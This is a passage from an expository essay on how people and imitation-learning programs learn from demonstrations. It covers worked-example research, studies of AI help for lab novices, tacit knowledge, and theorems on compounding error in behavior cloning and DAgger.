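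$$\frac{a+b}{c} = d \quad\rightarrow\quad a+b = cd \quad\rightarrow\quad a = cd - b$$

A beginner who attempts the problem without help may try to subtract $b$ first, get confused and start again. She has to keep in mind the equation, the goal and the moves she has already tried. The psychologist John Sweller argued that this search uses up the attention she needs for learning. He and Graham Cooper tested the idea on algebra students in 1985. Some students solved a series of problems, while others studied worked examples, each followed by a similar problem. The students who studied examples spent less time learning, and later solved problems of the same form faster and with fewer mistakes.

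Andy Matuschak's reading notes trace the experiment partly to de Groot's work on chess, which suggested that experts rely on a store of familiar patterns. Sweller and Cooper wanted students to build up such a store without having to search for solutions. But the students who studied examples learned how to solve only one type of equation, and they had no advantage on problems with a different structure.

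Their comparison group also had little help with the problems. In eight later studies, students used tutoring software that broke problems into smaller goals, gave hints and responded to each step. Adding worked examples still helped, but mainly by saving time. Much of the original benefit may therefore have come from sparing students a long, unguided search, which feedback can also do.

### When examples stop helping

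Slava Kalyuga and his colleagues found that the advantage of worked examples depends on how much the learner already knows. In their experiments with trade apprentices, published in 2001, beginners learned more from worked examples than from solving problems. As the apprentices gained experience, the advantage disappeared, and eventually they learned more by solving problems. Researchers call this the *expertise reversal effect*.

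The benefit fades because a student who can already solve the equation above learns nothing from reading the solution, while solving another one gives her practice. Kalyuga argues that an experienced learner also has her own way of seeing the problem, and comparing it with a detailed explanation takes effort she could have used for something else. The experiments show that the reversal happens, but it is difficult to tell how much comes from this effort and how much from the lost practice.

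The surgical trials described earlier seem to show the opposite, since Edwards and colleagues suggested that medical students needed some experience before advice could improve their technique. But a worked example in algebra shows every step, and anyone who can write can carry out those steps, whereas advice on how to hold an instrument refers to sensations that a medical student has never had. Beginners benefit most from explanation when they can already carry out the actions it mentions.

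### Explaining an example to oneself

The solution above omits the reason for multiplying by $c$ before subtracting $b$. Since $c$ divides everything on the left-hand side, removing it first leaves a simple sum. A student who works this out can handle an equation of a different form, which a student who memorizes "multiply, then subtract" cannot do. Worked examples, like recordings, omit reasons, and some learners supply them themselves.

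In 1989, Michelene Chi and her colleagues asked a small group of students to think aloud while studying worked examples in mechanics, and then gave them problems to solve. One example, about a weight hanging from three strings, treated the knot where the strings met as "the body" but gave no reason. The knot is a good choice because all three strings pull on it and it stays still, so the three forces must cancel out. The students who later solved the most problems had offered many more explanations like this while reading. They also noticed more often when they didn't understand something. The weaker students tended to say that they understood, and then went back to copy from the examples when solving problems.

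Better students may explain more because they already understand more, so this study could not show that explaining causes learning. In 1994 Chi and others ran an experiment in which 14 schoolchildren explained each sentence of a text about blood circulation, while 10 others read the text twice. The children who explained learned more. Kiran Bisra and colleagues combined 69 such results in a 2018 meta-analysis, *Inducing Self-Explanation*, and found an average benefit of 0.55 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student prompted to explain would outscore about 71 percent of students who were not prompted. Explaining takes time, so some of this gain may come from studying longer.

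LearnLab's *Worked examples* lists two papers by Schworm and Renkl, from 2002 and 2006, reporting that students explained less to themselves when the materials did it for them. A teacher who wants students to cope with new problems may do better to ask why a step is right than to tell them, but only if the students know enough to find the answer. Most of the people who watched the stone-tool expert apparently never noticed that he turned the core over systematically, so they could hardly have explained to themselves why he did it.

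### Novices in a laboratory

A human teacher can notice what a learner has missed, but there are too few teachers. AI models can answer questions at any hour, and in 2025 the best of them outscored biologists on written tests of practical laboratory knowledge. Governments and AI companies worried that the models might also help untrained people acquire dangerous skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the models help novices with hands-on work.

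In one study, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attempted five tasks in a fully equipped laboratory over 39 four-hour sessions. They had no instructor and received only a goal for each task, but they could try as often as they liked. The researchers randomly gave 76 of them access to the internet, including videos, and the other 77 access to both the internet and the leading AI models of the time. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

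Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in keeping a cell culture healthy, which 69 percent of the AI group and 55 percent of the internet group managed to do. Even that difference could have been due to chance, though it was wider among people who attended nearly every session, at 80 percent with AI and 63 percent without.

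So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. At the rates they saw, they had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so they also looked at how far each person got. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked. Using a statistical model, they estimated an 81 to 96 percent probability that AI helped people progress, depending on the task. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

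Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, and the AI group rated it above any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a video can show sterile technique, or what healthy cells look like, better than text can. The ratings are weak evidence for this, because people tend to overestimate what they learn by watching, as the experiments with darts and juggling showed. But these participants had spent weeks trying things out, which should have corrected some of that overconfidence. The AI group's opinion of AI fell between the second week and the eighth, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

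The group without AI also did better than expected at cell culture. The researchers had thought it would be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the group succeeded using the internet, videos and repeated attempts. A determined beginner with time to practice can therefore learn at least some of what seems to require a teacher.

### Bad advice and newer models

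In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) examined the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that what the AI told them was often wrong, so the novices' lack of tacit knowledge may not fully explain the result. One task included a step that required no lab work, choosing the right components from a list on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly because they requested the right components. Many had also requested wrong ones, and their notebooks showed that only 29 used a combination and a method that could have worked.

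Twelve people completed that task, which is 21 percent of the whole group of 56 but 41 percent of the 29 who had correct advice. The lower figure makes manual skill look like the main obstacle. The 29 may have been more capable than the others, so the rest might not have done as well with the same advice. Still, much of what looked like missing skill in this task was a missing fact. Collins found something similar with the laser, where whole laboratories failed because they did not know that a wire had to be short, a detail anyone could have described.

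Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 avoid several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions, and they expect a new trial to find a larger benefit. No published study appears to have tested this by repeating the hands-on trial with these models. One of the trial's co-authors argues in a post for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that researchers should run such trials about every six months. Four new leading models came out during the hands-on trial.

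AI makes a much larger difference to work on a screen, where it can supply the answer as well as the explanation, than to laboratory work, where a person still has to handle the cells. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI beat novices with only the internet on seven of eight sets of biology tasks, and beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. But the AI models often did better alone than the novices did with them. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) gave some of 673 German IT apprentices access to AI. On tasks beyond their training, it raised their productivity by 26 to 31 percentage points without reducing their understanding of the tasks immediately afterward. Neither result shows that people had learned to do the work.

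### What practice has to add

Correct advice doesn't by itself give people the skill to follow it. In an experiment by Shelby Putt and colleagues, which Morgan and colleagues describe, people learned to make a two-sided stone tool from a teacher who either spoke or only gestured. Those who heard spoken instructions copied the teacher's technique more accurately, but they lacked the skill to carry it out well, and their tools were no better than the other group's. In the experiment with bricks, people who could talk to the expert used his method for most of their flakes but needed almost three times as many blows as he did to remove each one.

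Much longer training does not necessarily close this gap. *How Prediction Based on Sequence Detection in the Cerebellum* cites research by Dietrich Stout and others in which people practiced making stone tools for an average of 167 hours over 22 months. They clearly understood the task better by the end, but their control of the blow had improved little. Small errors in a strike can ruin the stone, and a person can't learn from a description how hard her own arm is hitting.

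Explanation is therefore most useful when a learner can perform the actions but does not know which to choose, or cannot see the reason for one. A beginner can turn a core over when told to, and can reinforce a basket's handle once she hears that the last one tore. Telling her to strike harder is less useful until she has struck a few times and has earlier blows to compare with the next.

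## What the human findings predict for machines that imitate

The beginners who watched the stone-tool expert copied his blows but missed their order. A behavior-cloning program would probably not make that mistake, because the record it learns from lists every action in order. Programs and people learn from demonstrations under different conditions, so some human findings apply to machines only with changes.

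### How a program differs from a person watching

Someone watching a darts player sees the arm move but has to guess what the throw feels like. A program that learns from an expert steering a robot arm through the throw receives the motor commands themselves, including the moment of release. Kardas and O'Brien's finding that 20 viewings helped no more than one is therefore weak evidence about such a program. If the record is a video, or if the robot's arm is heavier than the one the expert used, the program loses this advantage and has to work out its own commands, much as a person would.

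A program can also study millions of examples, whereas the grandmasters had four for each of AlphaZero's ideas. But more examples don't help with information that none of them record. If the cyclist's log has no column for speed, a policy trained on a million rides still can't determine when a lean needs sharp steering.

People also know from a lifetime of experience what other people are usually trying to do. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, recount what they call a legend about an early network that the army trained to spot tanks among trees. It did well until someone took new pictures. The original photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, describes a documented case in which a program recognized horses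 by a watermark on all its training pictures of horses. A person would have known that the watermark was irrelevant. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people want and why, so they may have more of this background than those programs did.

A machine may reach the same result by a method that people cannot use. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, recalls Hubert Dreyfus's prediction that no computer would beat a chess grandmaster. Dreyfus argued that masters see the board as a whole, while a computer has to calculate continuations, which soon become too numerous to manage. Computers won anyway, by calculating only a little further ahead than before. Research on people can therefore identify information that a copying program lacks without ruling out that another method will work.

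### Seven predictions

These predictions are for a program that has a finished record and no other training.

| Ability | Prediction | Gap responsible | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out routine sequences | Copying is enough | None | With plenty of examples, the program still gets ordinary sequences wrong |
| Recognizing patterns from recorded cues | Copying is enough if the experts are usually right | None, but missing results let the experts' errors through | The program does much worse than the experts on new cases similar to the old ones |
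| Recognizing patterns from unrecorded cues | Copying fails until someone finds the cue and records it, often with the help of experts' explanations | Missing cues | Adding the cue makes the program no better |
| Choosing what matters in a case | Copying works for common cases, but unusual ones require practice with feedback | Missing reasons and missing situations | The program matches experts on unusual cases without any feedback |
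| Recovering from mistakes | Copying fails, and the program needs practice with correction | Missing situations | A program trained only on smooth performances recovers as well as one that has practiced |
| Knowing why an action works | Copying fails, and the program needs explanations or experiments | Missing reasons | The program changes its action correctly when the usual reason no longer applies, though the record has no such case |
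| Following a community's changing norms | Copying works until the norms change, and then the program needs new records and correction by members | Missing situations | A program with only old records still matches the community after a change |

The following case is invented. A man had a bowel operation four days ago. Over six hours his pulse rises from 84 to 104 and his breathing from 16 to 22 breaths a minute, while his blood pressure and temperature stay normal. His nurse notices that he looks gray and has stopped joking with the man in the next bed. She calls the surgeon, who finds a leak in the bowel. A program has the hospital's records of thousands of earlier patients, which show each patient's hourly measurements and what the nurse did next.

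In a routine sequence, the nurse measures, charts and pages in a fixed order, and the records contain every step. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, call such actions *mimeomorphic*, meaning that anyone who repeats the movement reproduces the action, as with a salute.

*Recorded cues.* The rise in pulse and breathing appears in the data as a pattern in two columns of numbers. According to Kahneman and Klein, people need feedback to learn which patterns to trust. The program can do without feedback because the nurses' calls already reflect what the nurses learned from theirs. If the nurses tended to call too late for patients who never complain, the program would do the same.

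*Unrecorded cues.* The records have no column for a gray face or for silence, so they will show nurses sometimes calling when the numbers are only slightly abnormal and sometimes not calling when the numbers are the same. Practice would not help a program without a camera, because it still couldn't see the patient's face. Asking the nurses might help, as it did when interviewers recovered the signs of infection in newborns. A worried nurse also takes the pulse more often, so the timing of the measurements partly reflects her worry. A program that relied on this timing could do very well on old records and still fail on a ward where nobody was worried yet.

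*Choosing what matters.* If two patients have a pulse of 104 and one has just climbed the stairs, the nurse goes to the other first. With more patients and more complications, the possible combinations soon outnumber the recorded ones. The Dreyfus brothers thought people learn this kind of judgment by choosing a plan and living with the consequences. This is the least secure of the seven predictions, because the brothers' evidence came largely from interviews and grandmasters apparently learned something about what matters from AlphaZero's games without facing any such consequences.

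Because the nurse calls for help early, her records contain few patients whose decline went unnoticed for five hours. A program that misses the first signs will soon face a patient with falling blood pressure and have few, if any, examples of how to recover from its mistake. It could practice on simulated patients while a nurse supplied the right action at each point.

Nurses on this ward usually respond to low blood pressure by giving fluid, because most of their patients have lost some. If the patient's heart is failing, the same fluid can collect in his lungs. The program, which copies what the nurses do without knowing why, would give it anyway unless the records included enough patients with heart failure and identified them.

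*Changing norms.* The hospital now allows nurses to summon the emergency team without first asking a junior doctor. A machine could soon learn the new procedure from new records. How worried a nurse should be before she calls is harder to learn, because the staff settle that among themselves, and the answer may change after one bad night. Collins and Thorne call such actions *polimorphic*, meaning that the right movement depends on the social setting, as it does with a greeting.

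### Rules, networks and learning from results

By 1992 the Dreyfus brothers considered the attempt to build intelligence from rules and facts a failure. No one had managed to express everyday understanding as rules, and programmers found it extremely frustrating to question experts about the theory behind their decisions. With neural networks, programmers no longer had to state the rules. The designer still chose which features of a situation to represent, but the network learned from examples to connect situations with actions, which is essentially behavior cloning.

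Dreyfus and Dreyfus had a different objection to networks. Two networks can give the same answers on tens of thousands of training cases but completely different answers on new ones, because of details such as their initial settings. Human experts have also seen different cases, yet they mostly agree. The brothers attributed this agreement to schooling, which starts experts with the same rules and concepts. They argued that these leave a lasting imprint on the brain, even after the experts stop using them. By their reasoning, a network should learn concepts before it learns from cases, but nobody knew how to make it do so. The brothers still saw no theoretical reason why networks could not become expert in isolated fields such as chess.

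AlphaZero later learned to play expert chess without being taught human chess concepts, so such teaching evidently isn't necessary. But AlphaZero also learned from the results of its own games, which a copying program doesn't have. An engineer can easily test the objection for copying programs by training several on the same record from different starting points and checking whether they agree on new cases.

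Stuart Dreyfus later looked for the source of expertise in learning from results. He took up the idea in a 2004 paper, *Totally Model-free Learned Skillful Coping*, which Dreyfus and Rousse cite. Ten years later Dreyfus (2014), in *System 0*, based a fuller account on a form of reinforcement learning that Richard Sutton had published in 1988. The learner has an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which predicts how much reward is still to come. After each step, the method calculates how far the critic's prediction was off:

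$$\delta = r + V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $r$ is the reward received during the step, $V(s)$ is the critic's prediction before the step, and $V(s')$ is its prediction afterward. Suppose a baseball fielder scores 1 for reaching the ball and 0 for missing it. If the critic's estimate of his chances rises from 0.6 to 0.8 during a step, then $\delta$ is 0.2, and the method makes him more likely to take that step next time. This kind of learning is *model-free* because the fielder needs no theory of how balls fly.

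Dreyfus argues that the brain does something similar, with the chemical dopamine as the reward signal. People with amnesia can learn to read mirror-reversed text without remembering the lessons. When people trained for 15 weeks on a simplified form of Japanese chess, scans showed increasing activity in the brain areas he has in mind. These findings are good evidence that people can acquire skills from results without learning rules they could state. They are weaker evidence about experts, since reading mirrored text and playing a simplified game are very different from surgery.

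Dreyfus says that learning from results only "partially explains" skill. It requires feedback, and it works under a fixed *perspective*, his term for the sense of a situation that makes some things stand out. A fielder's perspective changes when he sees that he can't reach the ball, and the runners and the outfield wall suddenly matter. Dreyfus knows of no detailed explanation of how perspective works together with the rest of the system. Learning from results therefore does not yet explain how an expert comes to know what matters, though it may explain how she responds once she does.

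If Dreyfus is right, copying should often work. He describes expert skill as a direct mapping from situations to actions, and a program can learn such a mapping, however the expert acquired it, from a record that includes the relevant inputs. But the copy would have only the actor, which chooses actions, and not the critic, which predicts their success. Dreyfus notes that a person whose critic begins to predict badly can realize it is time to learn again. A cloned program has no such predictions to compare with events, so it would go on acting as before even if its results got worse.

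### Can a program pick up tacit knowledge from records?

In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, the economist David Autor (2014) asked what tacit knowledge means for jobs. Programmers cannot write down the rules workers follow if the workers cannot state them. Autor described machines that learn from human examples as an attempt to get around this by inferring the rules, though he thought tasks requiring common sense, adaptability or creativity still posed immense difficulties. *Tacit knowledge and future work debate* takes him to mean that tacit knowledge is uniquely human, which fits poorly with his description of those machines. In his lecture slides *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Autor, 2026), tacit knowledge distinguishes AI from traditional computing. He now also asks whether people can acquire judgment if AI does the routine work they used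 to learn from.

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could infer and state such rules. Cho and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a set of 320 conversations in which a child made a mistake in mathematics, each with a novice tutor's reply and an expert's. The model wrote a list of the steps experts follow. Earlier researchers had produced a three-step guide by interviewing four expert tutors. Cho and colleagues asked 456 people who had never tutored mathematics to reply to children's mistakes, and GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10.

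| Guidance the novices received | Average points behind the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| The experts' own three steps | 0.43 |
| Steps the model wrote without seeing conversations | 0.48 |
| Steps from the conversations, limited to three | 0.46 |
| Steps from the conversations, with no limit | −0.09 |

The novices with the best guidance scored about as well as the experts. The record clearly helped, but so did the freedom to write more than three steps, so the experts' guide may have done worse partly because of its format. The model's guidance beat the experts' guide mainly on how caring the replies sounded, not clearly on how useful they were. Praise for a child's effort is easy to add, and nobody measured whether any children learned more. The conversations also paired each expert reply with a novice's, which showed what experts do differently, and most demonstrations don't include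 that comparison.

Philosophers disagree about whether such models have tacit knowledge. Budding argues that they can, using Martin Davies's definition, on which a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if something inside it corresponds to the rule and causes its behavior, but the rule itself is not written out there. Her evidence includes an experiment in which researchers altered a language model's internal numbers so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The model then also said that people walking to the tower pass the Brandenburg Gate, which suggests that one stored association was behind several answers. Hubert Dreyfus argues in *A Phenomenology of Skill Acquisition* that learning and skilled action need no representations, and the experiment also counts against extending that view to language models. But a model that can say where the tower stands has put its knowledge into words,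 so this isn't tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense.

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) makes the stronger claim that nobody can write tacit knowledge down, even in principle, because the variables continuously affect one another. Riding a bicycle is a counterexample, since lean, speed and steering continuously affect one another, yet Polanyi's rule relates them in a single line. A program that imitates experts needs records of what they did, whether or not anyone can describe it.

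Collins's doubts concern knowledge that belongs to a community. In his 2024 paper he accepts that neural networks come much closer to human socialization than rule-based programs did, and that they can keep up with a changing society as far as the internet reflects it. But they have no early childhood, and Collins speculates that this is when people acquire the idea of truth, as their families keep calling the same thing by the same name. The internet, by contrast, offers every opinion at once. He thinks a conscious child who could read from birth but had only the internet would have the same problem.

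In his best example, he sent several gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard way of detecting the waves. One of them called it "professionally done", but they all chose to ignore it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, and the journal's authors mostly cited one another. Collins and Thorne argue that scientists learn to make such judgments by talking to colleagues, and that language models have no access to those conversations. Some of these signs leave traces in publication databases, and Collins and Thorne concede that a model might arrive at similar criteria by chance. But they argue that a purely statistical filter would also reject every radical new idea, while physicists know they might be missing "an unknown Einstein". One could test this by giving models and physicists the same new papers, including some from the fringe, and comparing which ones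 they would follow up.

Collins and Thorne also argue that when language models seem to get cleverer, this is often because people have written more about the problem or corrected the model by hand. But a program that can check its own results can improve even if nobody writes anything new, as AlphaZero did at chess. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) contrasts programs shaped by a verifier, from AlphaGo to AlphaProof Nexus, with language models shaped by people's preferences. Collins's argument is more convincing where no such check exists because the community itself decides what counts as right. For example, the ward staff settle how worried a nurse should be before she calls the emergency team.

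## Mathematical results on learning from demonstrations

Mathematicians can derive from a few assumptions how fast a program's errors multiply, so nobody has to build a nursing program to find out whether it would recover badly from its own mistakes. Their bounds on compounding error concern situations missing from the demonstrations. Other theorems deal with records that omit the cues experts used, the reasons for their actions, or the outcomes, without which nothing in the record marks the experts' mistakes. A theorem covers every program that meets its assumptions, which no experiment can do, but only observation can show whether a real hospital or robot meets them.

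### How mistakes accumulate

Take a task of 100 steps and a program with a 1 percent chance of going wrong at each step. If it always recovers at once, it spends one step in error on average. If it can never recover, it is still on course after $t$ steps only if it has avoided a mistake $t$ times in a row, which has a probability of $0.99^t$. Adding up the chances of being off course at each step gives

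$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.99^{t}\right)\approx 37.$$

The same error rate therefore leads to one bad step or about 37, depending on whether the learner recovers from the error. Task length also matters.

| Steps in the task | 10 | 20 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps in error with immediate recovery | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| Average steps in error with no recovery | 0.5 | 2 | 37 | 114 |

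If a program cannot recover from its mistakes, doubling a short task from 10 to 20 steps nearly quadruples the number of bad steps. The growth slows in longer tasks only because the program is already off course much of the time.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general limit of this kind for behavior cloning:

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

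Here $T$ is the number of steps, and $J$ is the total cost of following a policy to the end, with each step costing between 0 and 1. The expert's policy is $\pi^*$ and the copy is $\hat{\pi}$. The symbol $\varepsilon$ is how often the copy disagrees with the expert in the situations the expert gets into. $T$ is squared because the copy has $T$ chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps.

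For a 1 percent error rate and 100 steps, the limit on the extra cost is 100, which is no help because the total cost can't exceed 100. The limit is more informative for better copies. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, it is 10, and a program that never recovers spends an average of about 4.9 steps in error if its mistakes are equally likely at every step. If it makes all its mistakes on the first step, it must go wrong there in 10 percent of trials to average 0.1 percent over the whole task. It then spends all 100 steps of those trials in error, for an average of 10 steps per trial, equal to the limit. So nobody can lower the limit without further assumptions.

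### Correcting the learner in its own situations

Interactive imitation attacks the problem by collecting the missing situations. DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", comes from Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. The engineer trains a first policy on the expert's record.
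2. That policy performs the task, and the expert gives the right action for every situation it reached.
3. The engineer adds these pairs to all the earlier ones, trains a new policy and returns to step 2.
4. After a set number of rounds, the engineer keeps the policy that does best on fresh trials.

The expert can also take over some steps during the early rounds, when the policy might otherwise end up in situations that a better policy would never reach.

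For a policy that disagrees with the expert at a rate of $\eta$ in the situations it reaches *itself*, the limit becomes

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\eta,$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward. To see why, imagine handing control to the expert one step later each time. Each extra step under the learner's control brings a wrong action with probability $\eta$ on average, and that action costs at most $u$. Adding this up over $T$ steps gives $uT\eta$. If the expert can always put things right at a cost of five bad steps, then a 1 percent error rate over 100 steps adds at most five. Ross and colleagues proved that DAgger finds a policy with a guarantee of this form, apart from a small constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$.

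The guarantee depends on the *expert* being able to recover from the learner's mistakes. An expert cyclist can straighten out a beginner's wobble, so $u$ is small. A surgeon who takes over after a trainee has cut an artery may not be able to rescue the operation. Here $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound again grows with the square of $T$. The policy must also be flexible enough to imitate the expert in the unusual situations the learner gets into, or $\eta$ will stay high however many rounds there are.

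Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. The program had to learn to steer from the screen image, using a person's steering as the example. Ordinary cloning did not improve with more of the person's laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no examples of recovering from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart no longer fell off the track after 15 rounds of training of about one lap each. In a Super Mario game, the clone often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped before getting close to one. DAgger's training included those positions, so its policies learned to get free.

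DAgger helped much less in reading handwritten words, where it raised accuracy from 83.6 to 85.5 percent. The only input that depended on the program's own behavior in this task was its guess at the previous letter. We would expect a smaller benefit here if DAgger works by training the learner on situations that its own actions create.

### When plain cloning needs no correction

For more than a decade, many researchers took the squared term to mean that cloning is inherently worse than interactive training on long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this is often wrong. The older bound takes the error rate as given, whereas they asked how far a set of complete demonstrations brings it down. They studied the version of cloning introduced at the start, which makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. For an expert who always does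 the same thing in the same situation, they proved that the copy's expected score falls short of the expert's by at most

$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

In this formula, $R$ is the maximum score for a whole trial, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, $\delta$ is 5 percent and each of 100 steps is worth up to one point. About 8,500 demonstrations then guarantee a shortfall of at most one point. Doubling the task to 200 steps doubles that number to about 17,000, whereas the older analysis would have quadrupled it. These are worst-case figures, and a real program may need far fewer demonstrations.

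The proof considers whole trials instead of single steps. Until their first disagreement, the copy and the expert pass through the same situations, so the share of trials in which they ever disagree is the same whichever is in control. If that share is $p$, the copy loses at most $pR$ points, and the guaranteed upper limit on $p$ falls in proportion to $1/n$ however long the trials are. The copy seldom makes a first mistake, though it may be no better at recovering from one. This weakens the prediction that a program must practice to cope with its own errors, at least where demonstrations are plentiful.

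Besides plenty of data, the result requires a consistent expert, a candidate policy that matches the expert exactly, and a policy that applies the same rule throughout the task. If the policy learns a separate rule for each step, the number of candidates grows rapidly with the length of the task, and the dependence on the square of that length returns. DAgger can help in this case. If the expert's choices vary at random, the number of demonstrations needed may grow with the square of the length, and in the worst case interactive training needs just as many. If no candidate matches the expert, the length of the task can again multiply any remaining error.

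Foster and colleagues also describe tasks in which interaction is much better for reasons unrelated to length. In one, the expert's first action follows a rule too complicated to learn from a few examples, but a mistake in that action is simple to fix. A learner who practices only has to learn the fix, not the rule that cloning must reproduce. Similarly, a cook might season a soup by a routine too elaborate to reconstruct from recordings, but anyone can learn to taste the soup and add salt.

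Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. Longer trials did not make the copies worse relative to the expert in a simulation of a two-legged walker or in an Atari game, but they did in a task of closing brackets in the right order. Longer strings of brackets require a more complicated policy, which the formula represents as a larger number of candidates. The copies had the same design as the experts, so the researchers knew that a matching policy existed, which an engineer recording nurses would not know.

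### Why physical movement can be harder

The bounds above count each action as either the same as the expert's or different, so a program that steers 2.01 degrees when the expert steered 2 has made an error, even though the difference hardly matters for one turn of the handlebars. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner with $n$ examples can reduce the size of its errors to about $1/n$ and still never match the expert exactly. Its error rate is then 100 percent, so the bounds give no useful guarantee.

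They also proved that, for some physical systems, the error in use exceeds the error on the expert's record by a factor that grows at least as fast as $1.05^T$, up to a ceiling, where $T$ is the number of steps. Leaving constants aside, that factor is about 130 for 100 steps, 17,000 for 200 and 300 million for 400. The error grows this way even though these systems settle down after a disturbance, both when left alone and under the expert's control.

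The proof relies on two systems that the learner can't tell apart. As a simplified example, imagine two boats that each drift back onto a straight course when nobody touches the tiller. Pushing the tiller left turns the bow right on one boat and left on the other. Each helmsman pushes the correct way for his own boat, but both hold their course so well that the learner can't tell from the record which way they push or how the boat responds. A program that learns to push the wrong way makes every deviation larger. If each push enlarges it by 5 percent, a deviation of a tenth of a degree becomes 13 degrees after 100 steps. A program that never touched the tiller would be safe, because each boat straightens out by itself, but it would not be imitating the helmsman.

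The theorem covers every training method that uses only the expert's record, if the resulting policy is simple. A simple policy responds only to the current situation and changes its action smoothly as the situation changes, and any random variation it adds is the same in every situation. Engineers can avoid the theorem's limits by using other kinds of policy. Some robots commit to a short sequence of actions before looking again, and some choose among actions at random in a way that depends on the situation. Simchowitz and colleagues found that both techniques reduced the error in a simulation of one of the difficult systems. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations also solve the problem, even for plain cloning. If a system is unstable when left alone, as a slow bicycle is, every method that has only ordinary expert records fails in the worst case.

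The walker in the experiments by Foster and colleagues also makes continuous movements, and cloning worked well for it. The two findings are compatible because a worst-case result shows that some systems are this bad, but not that this walker is one of them. The results differ mainly in their assumptions.

| Result | Main assumptions | Growth of the loss with the length of the task |
|---|---|---|
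| Ross and Bagnell, cloning | A given error rate in the expert's situations | Up to the square |
| Ross and colleagues, DAgger | The expert labels the learner's situations and can recover cheaply | In proportion |
| Foster and colleagues, cloning | A consistent expert, an exactly matching candidate and one rule for all steps | In proportion |
| Simchowitz and colleagues, any method using only the record | Continuous actions, a simple policy and no knowledge of how the system responds | Exponential in the worst case |

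### When the record leaves out the deciding cue

Suppose an expert treats the 20 percent of patients who show a certain sign, but the record contains nothing about the sign or anything related to it, so the program can't tell the patients apart. The cloning formula then favors a policy that treats each patient with a probability of 20 percent, because that matches the expert's rate. If the engineer instead has the program always choose the more likely action, it never treats anyone. For 1,000 patients, the two programs would do the following on average.

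| | Treats 20 percent at random | Never treats |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that agree with the expert's | 680 | 800 |
| Patients in need who get treatment | 40 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Patients treated unnecessarily | 160 | 0 |

The random program agrees with the expert in $0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 68$ percent of cases. The other program agrees in 80 percent but misses every patient who needs help, so a high rate of agreement doesn't rule out complete failure. The guarantee from Foster and colleagues doesn't apply here because no policy that uses only the record can match the expert, and the expert also appears to act at random.

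The history of a case may contain traces of a cue that was not recorded. A worried nurse, for instance, may take the pulse more often. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, studies records in which the expert knew things that nobody logged. A policy that uses past events can recover part of that knowledge, but hidden influences can also create misleading patterns. For example, airline tickets sell well at high prices during the holidays, and a program without data on holidays might infer that raising prices increases sales.

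One remedy is to find something that affects the outcome only through the action. Fuel costs change ticket prices without changing how much people want to travel, so the change in sales after fuel costs change can be used to estimate the effect of ticket prices. The ticket data cannot prove that fuel costs have no other effect on sales, so this has to be assumed. Shao notes that identifying true effects despite hidden influences always requires such assumptions.

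### Copying an effect instead of a cause

Extra information can also make a program worse at imitating an expert. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A program that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded driving very well but fails on the road, where the light stays off until the program brakes. A program with the dashboard covered has to learn to brake for pedestrians, and drives better. This is *causal confusion*, in which a program learns to respond to something that accompanies the expert's action instead of to its cause.

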